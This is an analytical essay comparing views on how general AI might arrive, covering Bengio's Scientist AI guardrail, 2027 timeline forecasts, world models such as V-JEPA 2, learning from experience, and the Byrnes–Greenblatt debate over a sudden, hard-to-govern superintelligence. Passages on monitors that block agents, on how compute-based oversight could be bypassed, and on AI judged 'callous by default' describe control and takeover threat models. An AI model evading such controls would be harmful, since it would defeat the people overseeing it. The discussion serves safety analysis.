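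A Scientist AI would differ from a language model in how it treats human behaviour. A language model trained to imitate sales letters learns to write persuasive ones, while a Scientist AI would treat the letters as evidence and might estimate how likely the product is to work and why the seller says it does.

Bengio and colleagues see three uses for the Scientist AI. It could help human scientists, for example by choosing informative experiments. It could help researchers design smarter AI more safely. It could also act as a guardrail on other companies' agents. If an agent tried to delete files to free up space, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause serious harm, and would block it if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

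They suggest several ways to stop such a system from becoming an agent itself. Its training goal would not depend on its effects on the real world. It could also answer questions about an imaginary world in which it does not exist, so that its forecast of an election could not be a disguised attempt to influence the result. They expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

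The proposal is a research plan, and its strongest guarantee applies only in the limit of very large computing power. The system would also be easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The same loop turns a language model into an agent, and the demand for cheap labour gives people a reason to build it. Bengio and colleagues accept that laws and security would have to prevent this. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits.

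### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027", has put dates on the argument. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

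The most important source for Lifland and colleagues was METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a pace about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They then projected future progress in several ways.

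| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI helps staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
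| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because several rely on data from Anthropic. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders cannot check it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The forecasters have several possible explanations but have not settled on one.

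Their dates have also moved a lot within a year. In January 2026 the group expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. By April its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected AI to be able to replace a company's programmers by mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Given these swings, 2027 is better treated as a serious possibility than as the expected date.

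### A trend or a mechanism

Researchers have found that language models improve fairly regularly with more data and computing power, patterns they call scaling laws. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that people are treating this trend as if it were a mechanism. In a talk reported by R&D World, he said that scaling laws are only "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and that "Moore's Law ran out."

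Marcus's examples of slowing progress, Llama 4 and GPT-5, date from 2025, and later models have far surpassed both. But he is still right that a curve that fits past models does not explain why the next one should be more general. Mother Jones also notes that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power, and those increases may not continue.

In reply, defenders of the argument point out that no proposed limit has stopped progress so far. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind names scarce high-quality data, diminishing returns from larger models and the physical limits of infrastructure as possible obstacles, according to *Что будет после AGI* (2026). METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic.

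That reply is enough to justify a safety plan, because a company should prepare for a reasonably likely danger even if it cannot prove the danger will come. It is much weaker support for predicting that the danger will come in a particular year. Moore's law also continued past many predictions of its end before it slowed.

Training by reward strengthens whatever skills the reward can measure, which supports part of the argument. It also gives a reason to expect slower progress in work that is hard or impossible to check, such as choosing a research direction or running a company. Agents could still become general if the skills they learn on checkable tasks carry over to that work.

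## The view that general intelligence needs a different kind of model

Some of the best-known AI researchers think the companies are scaling the wrong thing. Most of them accept that language models are useful but expect them to fall short of general intelligence because the models lack something basic. Yann LeCun thinks the models don't understand how the physical world behaves. David Silver and Rich Sutton think AI needs to learn mainly from its own experience. François Chollet thinks the missing ability is learning a new skill from very little practice, and Gary Marcus thinks it is reasoning with explicit rules.

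*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the debate over when AGI might arrive, separates two questions: whether more computing power will keep improving AI, and whether those improvements will lead to general intelligence. Even a lot of progress in coding therefore need not change LeCun's view. He told Wired that language models were becoming "really good at generating code" but that this would not lead to human-level intelligence, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

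### Predicting a scene without drawing it

LeCun objects that a language model predicts likely words regardless of whether they are true, and keeps no lasting memory of what happens to it. He also thinks intelligence starts with action rather than words. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end.

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In its abstract, which Benzon posted on the forum LessWrong, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals. His answer combines a world model, built-in motivations and a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

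Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts the next frame pixel by pixel has to place every leaf, which is impossible to get right and doesn't matter. A JEPA predicts a summary of the next frame instead. The summary can include the ball's path, which is predictable, and leave out the leaves.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to build, puts this idea into practice. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe three stages.

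The first stage teaches the model to summarise video. A network called the encoder turns each small patch of a clip into a list of numbers, its encoding. The training program hides some patches, and a second network, the predictor, uses the visible ones to predict the encodings of the hidden ones. A copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and supplies the right answers. Training then reduces the error:

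error = | predicted encoding − actual encoding |

This error would trivially be zero if every patch had the same encoding. To prevent that, Meta updates the copy slowly, as a running average of the encoder's weights, instead of training it directly. It trained the encoder, which has about a billion weights, on more than a million hours of internet video.

The second stage adds actions. Meta froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Each action is seven numbers, which give the change in the gripper's position, in its angle and in how far it is open. The predictor learns to predict the encoding of the next frame, a quarter of a second later, from the current frame and an action. The videos included failed attempts, and nobody labelled them or gave the model a reward.

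In the third stage the model plans. A person gives it a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in the gripper. The program encodes the photograph and the current camera view, draws a batch of random actions, and predicts where each would lead. It scores each action by how far the result is from the goal:

score = | predicted encoding after the action − encoding of the goal |

The program keeps the actions with the lowest scores, generates similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot carries out the best action, the camera takes a new picture, and the planning starts again. In one test, the program scored 800 possible actions in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 for each movement of the arm. Planning each movement took 16 seconds.

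### What V-JEPA 2 can do

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learns by imitating recorded movements. They had trained Octo further on the same collection of robot recordings. Each figure below is an average across the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
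|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 clearly did better, though the exact percentages are unreliable. The arm succeeded far more often at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, even though placing a box requires grasping it. The two tasks used different goal photographs, and chance can change the percentages a lot in only 20 trials.

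A second comparison bears more directly on LeCun's argument. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 in a single laboratory with Cosmos, a world model that generates video and was trained on 20 million hours of footage. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%, while Cosmos never succeeded with either. Cosmos also needed four minutes for each action, so a full attempt would have taken more than an hour. Because it was so slow, the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many actions as V-JEPA 2. The test therefore shows that predicting encodings takes much less computation than generating video, but not how well Cosmos would plan if it could consider as many actions.

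V-JEPA 2 also relied heavily on human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it photographs of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the program switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. Without the intermediate photographs, the model would have had to plan further ahead, where its errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked.

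The model has the same difficulty looking ahead when it predicts what people will do. In a test on kitchen videos, its top five guesses included the person's action one second later about 40% of the time, compared with 28% for the previous best system. Its accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

V-JEPA 2 is a long way from general intelligence and much narrower than a chatbot. Meta had to connect its encoder to a language model to make it answer questions about videos. It also has more in common with language models than LeCun's criticism might suggest, since its networks are transformers and it improved when Meta made it larger and gave it more data. LeCun mainly disputes what a model should learn to predict.

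Other researchers doubt that watching video can teach a system to act. The chapter on robots in AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that a passive observer usually learns which things go together, while an agent with a body can test what causes what. V-JEPA 2 partly answers this objection. After learning from a million hours of video, it needed only 62 hours of robot data to do simple tasks, but the video alone was not enough.

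LeCun's company, AMI Labs, plans to build a "universal world model" that could be the basis for a general system, but he has given no date for its first model. Pascale Fung of AMI Labs argued in July 2026 that JEPA has a natural structural advantage over world models that generate images, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*. The company has kept its progress largely secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), so the case for its approach still depends mostly on the work at Meta.

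World models are at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", comparing them to OpenAI's 2019 language model. They will need much more data to improve as much as language models have since then, and useful video is harder to find than text. Some start-ups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

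### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that language models lack knowledge that no person has written down. Silver and Sutton accept that imitation has made these models very broad, but doubt that it can make them superhuman at most important things. They point out that an AI trained only on writings from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the actions of spirits. People moved past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want AI to do the same.

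Their main example is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017 to learn games without human examples. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead along the most promising sequences of moves and choose a move.

AlphaZero then plays against itself. Each game ends with a score of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's estimates closer to the final scores, and its move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network has slightly better moves to learn from. As the network improves, so does the search. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play those games.

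This method needs a perfect simulator, so that the system can play millions of games, and an indisputable score. Few real-world problems have either. Silver and Sutton say that such systems never progressed from simulations to open-ended problems, and that the field largely dropped them once human data offered a quicker way to make AI broadly capable.

Silver and Sutton think AI can now make that leap by taking its rewards from measurable events in the world. At present, an expert might read an AI's cake recipe and judge whether it looks good. They would rather have someone bake the cake and report how it tastes. If a user wanted to get fit, the reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A separate network would choose which measurements to use for each goal and adjust its choice if the user was unhappy. The agent would also keep learning for months or years, instead of starting afresh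 with each conversation.

These rewards are much weaker than the result of a chess game. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as a reward for an agent that teaches Spanish, but a student can learn to pass an exam without being able to hold a conversation. The rewards also come slowly. AlphaZero could finish a game in moments, while a fitness plan may take months to show an effect, and by then it is hard to tell which advice worked.

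The approach has done best where a computer can check the answer. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million using a program that checks proofs. It became the first AI to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Since then, the big companies have made the same kind of practice, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a standard part of training language models.

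Silver and Sutton therefore seem right that experience can take AI beyond its human examples. So far, though, learning from experience has improved language models instead of replacing them. Silver and Sutton allow for this in their essay, writing that the shift may already have begun in language models. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, is making a more radical bet that superintelligence can emerge without any imitation of human data. The publication Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

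### Quick learning and explicit rules

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, objects to measuring intelligence by skill because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any one task with enough data and practice. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

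For example, a teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving practice to get a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Judged by practice alone, the teenager learns far more efficiently. But the teenager also starts with 16 years of experience of the physical world and whatever evolution built in, and both count under Chollet's definition. Nobody can reliably measure either, so the definition is hard to apply.

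By this standard AlphaZero is extremely skilled but not very intelligent, since it needed a huge number of practice matches to learn each game. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for the ability he thinks is missing. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

Chollet prefers to solve such problems with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits all the examples. If a puzzle's rule is to flip each shape and turn it red, the program might have three steps: find the shapes, flip them and recolour them. Two or three examples can be enough to identify the program, which then works exactly on new grids. The drawback is that the search grows quickly with the program's length. With 20 possible operations, there are 3.2 million five-step programs and about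 10 trillion ten-step ones. He wants a neural network to suggest which programs to try first, much as AlphaZero's network suggests moves.

Chollet also thinks that language models have drawn effort away from such ideas. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). This claim can't be tested, because nobody knows what researchers would have found if they had pursued those ideas instead.

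Gary Marcus also wants to combine neural networks with symbols and rules. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he calls language models "deeply flawed imitators" and says that for 25 years he has heard promises that a little more data would fix their problems.

Suppose a hospital needs a rota in which no nurse works two nights in a row. A language model can write a plausible rota that breaks this rule. In a neurosymbolic system, the language model would translate the request into precise constraints, and a separate program, called a solver, would either find a rota that meets them all or prove that none exists. Any rota the solver finds is guaranteed to meet the constraints, but the language model may have translated the request incorrectly.

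Engineers already use solvers to check computer chips and software, and the AAAI report calls for more work on similar guarantees for AI agents that work alone. But purely symbolic AI has a poor record as a route to general intelligence. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules, but the program missed whatever the doctors could not put into words. Sutton reached the opposite conclusion to Marcus. In "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build human knowledge into a machine.

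In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a neural network searches for proofs and a rule-based program checks them. This suggests that the two can work together. In this limited sense, the company has already adopted part of the neurosymbolic approach.

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs thinks people invent new concepts by constantly revising a web of existing ones, and that a model with fixed weights cannot do this. It would be hard to show that a machine had invented a new concept, because the idea might already be in its training data.

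### How many researchers share these doubts

A researcher can think that scaling is not enough without knowing what should replace it. Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence divides the recent history of AI into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He expects computing power to remain important for testing new ideas, but not to substitute for them.

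The best-known evidence that others agree is a survey for the 2025 AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (cited in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students.

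Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, but the question was much broader than his argument because it covered all current approaches, which could include world models and reinforcement learning as well as language models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. And the AAAI published its report in March 2025, before much of the recent progress from RLVR.

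Those who answered the questions on reasoning were more sympathetic to Marcus. Nearly 62% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons as well as a person. They had chosen the topic themselves, so the questions may have attracted people who already worked on such methods.

The publication Cybernews ran a newer survey of 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they do not show that doubts about scaling have fallen from 76% to 52%. The newer figure also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way because the sample was small.

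In the same survey, some respondents who said AGI needs a breakthrough did not expect a long wait. About 22% of all respondents thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years, for a total of about 66%. Since 52.4% said AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have thought both that AGI needs or needed a breakthrough and that it is already here or will arrive within about five years.

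AI itself might make the breakthrough, as OpenAI and Anthropic hope. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a stronger form of scepticism, in which current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the design that would. Someone who doubts only that current systems can become AGI could still expect language models to lead to it indirectly.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and think surveys of predictions hide how uncertain and divided scientists are. These surveys are best read as evidence that many people who know the field have doubts about scaling, rather than as a forecast.

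### Whether the alternatives would be safer

A better route to general intelligence could also be more dangerous, and the critics differ on how safe their own systems would be. LeCun is confident that his would be safe. AMI Labs says it wants to build systems that are "controllable and safe", according to The News International, and argues that agents will be more reliable if they can predict the consequences of their actions. LeCun's 2022 design includes a built-in cost function that training cannot change. He has argued that designers could use such functions as guardrails, so that the planner would reject any action it predicted would lead to a forbidden result.

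A rule that the system cannot ignore would be an advantage over a language model, which developers can only train to behave well. But the rule works only if the designers have described the harm correctly and the world model predicts it. V-JEPA 2 becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts, and many serious harms take a long time to appear. A planner that tries thousands of actions may also find one that the model wrongly predicts is harmless.

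Silver and Sutton are more worried about the systems they propose. They say that agents which pursue long-term goals on their own will give people fewer chances to step in, and that AI which stops thinking in human terms may be harder to understand. They also see some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour, and its users could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone exploits a loophole, and accept that it offers no guarantee.

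They also hope that the physical world will slow things down, because even an AI that designs a drug in a day must wait for clinical trials. It would slow things down much less in software and mathematics, where an agent can try something and have the result checked within seconds.

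## The view that the most dangerous research is outside the big companies

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI built like a brain might behave, agrees with LeCun that language models will not reach superintelligence, but he does not find this reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that somebody will eventually find a far more efficient kind of AI, that a small group with a few computers could do it, and that hardly anyone will notice until the system is close to superhuman. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump in ability.) He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, and so are preparing for a different problem from the one he expects.

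### The brain as a proof

Byrnes thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that starts from random settings and learns to see, speak, move and reason. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people with brains of this same design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

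He illustrates what this core does with a person learning to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot. The person works it out within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. He says people who expect language models to run restaurants tend to imagine collecting restaurant owners' emails as training data, or building a simulated restaurant for the models to practise in. He expects brain-like AI, by contrast, to pick up such skills by itself as it goes along.

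The brain is proof that a general learner can exist, but not that language models cannot become one. Byrnes believes they cannot, and he says openly that he will not argue for this in the essay. No one knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of conflicting theories, and simulations based on them have no practical use.

Some readers doubted that the cortex is so different. One, who had modelled other parts of the brain, thought the cortex and language models both build a large predictive model of the world, and that the missing pieces are in other parts of the brain. If so, companies could add those pieces to a language model instead of replacing it. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer match its performance without clearly beating it, which might mean they all share the same limit. But developers train those alternatives much as they train transformers, so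 they are weak evidence about an algorithm that learns differently.

### Byrnes's estimates of compute and labour

Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps what a brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000.

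In practice he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and to finish training in a couple of weeks. His figures depend on his opinions about what the brain computes, and it is hard to estimate how many steps an undiscovered algorithm would need. Another commenter compared chips with the brain by how many connections each can follow per second, and gave a figure of about 5,000 modern chips to match one brain. That figure came from a chatbot, and the commenter had not checked it.

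He also gives an unusually low estimate, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, of the work needed to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. Fifteen researchers could do 30 person-years of work in two years. In the "AI 2027" scenario, which assumes that language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

The difference comes from how each kind of AI gets its knowledge. A language model copies from human writing, so it becomes useful early and then, in Byrnes's view, struggles to go beyond what people know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models cannot, it would already have nearly all the parts it needed. Its developers could then make it larger and faster, and run many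 copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Byrnes thinks the danger is hard to see because a new method attracts attention and money only when it does something language models cannot, and every improvement in language models makes that harder. He expects at most two years between the first impressive results and superintelligence, and he does not rule out getting from one to the other in a single training run. He also expects such an AI to be callous by default, because it would learn from rewards. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", but says that nobody really knows.

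### What rules and campaigns would miss

If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments would gain little by monitoring every giant data centre. A rule that covered only training runs as large as GPT-4's would miss the kind he predicts, which would be a thousand times smaller.

Governments would have to control the research itself, which he thinks is hopeless. The people most likely to find the method are testing small "toy" models and posting their papers and code online. He notes that US export restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it from spreading and did not survive a constitutional challenge. He does see some value in modest measures, such as letting companies cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

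Byrnes also worries that campaigns against language models could help researchers who are trying to replace them, because those researchers can tell campaigners that they are on the same side. According to *Foom & Doom 1*, almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in terms that suggest safety, such as "robustness" or "controllability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken. AMI Labs describes its systems in similar terms, although it has a billion dollars and is not hidden.

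Byrnes offers no solution. A campaign could instead warn about future AI in general, but he concedes that people did this for decades and were mostly ignored until language models gave the public a concrete example.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote the most detailed reply in the comments. If AGI arrives before 2035, he gives a 65% chance that it comes basically from scaling up language models, and perhaps a 30% chance that superintelligence does. He mainly disagrees about how suddenly a new method would become powerful.

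He expects researchers to build a poor version of any new method before they build a good one. He says language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but reaching today's models took many years. The poor version could already beat people at some tasks while being 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap would take time.

Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human data or with language models. That would make it useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, which would give the world warning. He expects the method to work first on a very large number of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. In that case, rules on data centres would cover the first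 dangerous version.

Greenblatt puts the chance of a basement scenario at about 3%, meaning that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years, so the 3% does not apply to the whole view. Greenblatt also gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, it will suddenly jump ahead by at least two years of normal progress. He thinks people in AI safety somewhat underrate that possibility.

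### How far AlphaZero had to climb

Byrnes says that AlphaZero needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become strongly superhuman. Greenblatt tried to estimate how much more it needed.

Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations, which show how far someone is from the average. He defines a skilled human as two standard deviations above the median, which in a normal distribution means better than about 98% of other players. He puts the best human at 4.5 and a strongly superhuman system at 7.5, so a system has to improve by 5.5 standard deviations to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman.

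He then asks how much skill extra computation buys. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives the working, which uses AlphaGo Zero, a closely related Go program. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the 1,000th-best human to a little above the best. That is about 1.9 standard deviations for a bit less than three times the computation, or around four for every tenfold increase. Greenblatt read these figures off a graph, and progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, so he widens the range to between two and four. The computation needed is then:

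extra computation = 10^(5.5 ÷ standard deviations gained per tenfold increase)

This gives 24 times at the fast end and about 560 at the slow end. Greenblatt rounds the likely range to 30 to 300 times. The table shows the results of the same formula for two other estimates from Redwood Research. The last column uses Greenblatt's 2025 rate, in which AI gains the equivalent of 15 times more computation each year.

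| Basis for the estimate | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | Extra computation for the climb | Time at the 2025 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain size and IQ, highest estimate | 6 | 8 times | 9 months |
| Go, fast end | 4 | 24 times | 1.2 years |
| Go, slow end | 2 | 560 times | 2.3 years |
| Greenblatt's guess for AI in general | 1.2 | 38,000 times | 3.9 years |

Greenblatt prefers the bottom row, which he bases mainly on how language models have improved at exams and programming contests. In that row, each tenfold increase also provides three times as many copies and a little more speed, so the row understates the total gain. He gives less weight to the top row, which is based on the weak correlation between brain size and IQ. But Byrnes is forecasting a brain-like AI, so the brain is arguably the better guide for his case, if such a long extrapolation from small differences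 between people is reliable.

The amount of computation the new method needs at the start probably matters more than the multiple by which it must then increase. If the first skilled system runs on one gaming card, a well-funded laboratory can get 560 cards the same week. If it already fills a large data centre, even a 24-fold increase would take years of building or a much better algorithm. The AlphaZero estimate therefore does not settle the argument unless we know the starting amount.

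### Byrnes's answers

Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI will work badly before it works well, but he thinks the bad versions will do nothing that language models can't, and so will go unnoticed. The short gap he predicts begins only after that stage.

Another commenter objected that evolution improves things in small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful by itself. There might be 20 separate innovations, each producing a more capable AI. A different reader replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may get nothing to move until the last part is in place.

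Byrnes argues that imitation can get in the way of learning. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, says "huh?" and tries to work out what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words would hinder her. Greenblatt replied that language models do more than repeat, since practice on random computer code makes them better at quite different tasks. He also objected to Byrnes's comparison of language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. If the comparison holds, he argued, language models will automate a large share of human work before a new method overtakes them, and the new method will use vast computing power, as AlphaGo's successors did, which a basement project would not have.

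Byrnes returned to efficiency in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). If researchers usually get close to the best possible version of a method quickly, there will be no long period of gradual improvement to slow the new AI down. He looked at nanochat, a small recent model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 but costs $73 to train instead of about $43,000. He suggests the 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from tuning the software to the chips, and only 5 from better learning algorithms. Excluding the transformer itself, he estimates that core algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year.

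He admits he wrote the post quickly and is no expert on the subject. The figure could also support Greenblatt. If a new method started out 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, gains of 30% a year would take about 26 years to close the gap. Byrnes's conclusion holds only if researchers do most of the tuning while the method is still a toy, as he expects.

### What would count against each side

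Byrnes's test for AGI is whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help. A language-model agent that did this would refute his starting point. A brain-like system that earned money for years at a modest level would count against his claim of a short gap. So would one that worked much better with human text mixed in. Greenblatt's view would be hard to defend if a small team trained a system from scratch on a few chips, without imitation, and it did useful intellectual work beyond what any language model can do.

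These tests are lopsided. A weak brain-like system does not count against Byrnes, because he can regard it as not yet impressive. And if he is right, the evidence against Greenblatt will appear at most two years before superintelligence, and possibly only days before.

In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes maintained that brain-like AI would not need a long series of improvements. Some of the results that followed in autumn fit his essay badly. In 2025 he had compared language models to search engines and code editors, and did not expect them to become much more than that for researchers. He had also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have an elegant answer nobody had found. A mathematician has since proved the hypothesis with Claude, and METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably.

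Neither result shows that a language model can run a large project alone, which Byrnes says they cannot do. But both weaken his case that outsiders will make the discovery. If language-model agents help to find the new algorithm, the companies that run the most agents have a good chance of finding it first. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and said he was not sure he cared, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. But if those companies did find it first, the dangerous research would be back inside the big companies, where outsiders have at least some chance of seeing it.

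## The view that more compute gives capable agents without general intelligence

Byrnes and Greenblatt both expect somebody to build a general intelligence, but they disagree about who will build it and how. Others think the companies' present course leads to AI that is very good at some work and poor at other work, even as the models grow. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, calls this "broader narrow intelligence". He accepts that larger models cover a huge range of tasks, but points out that people still have to choose the data, design the rewards and tune the system, and that this takes far more people for a leading model in 2026 than it did for a narrow one in 2016.

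The best-known arguments for this view differ. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist, thinks developers have to add skills one field at a time. Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, thinks many limited systems can supply everything a general agent would. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think institutions and messy, open-ended work will determine the pace of change, however good the models get.

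### Skill that follows the training

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI's uneven abilities, according to The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*. In 2024 he wrote that a person's abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood, while a language model can excel at one task and fail badly at another, and it is hard to predict which. In late 2025, several chatbots told a software engineer to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when he asked whether to walk or drive, even though he had said he needed to take his car there.

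The next model may well fix a mistake like that. But Karpathy traces the pattern to training by reward, which works best on checkable tasks. If he is right, strategy, creative work and anything that takes common sense will lag behind unless skills from checkable tasks happen to carry over, and more spending on this kind of training could make AI more uneven.

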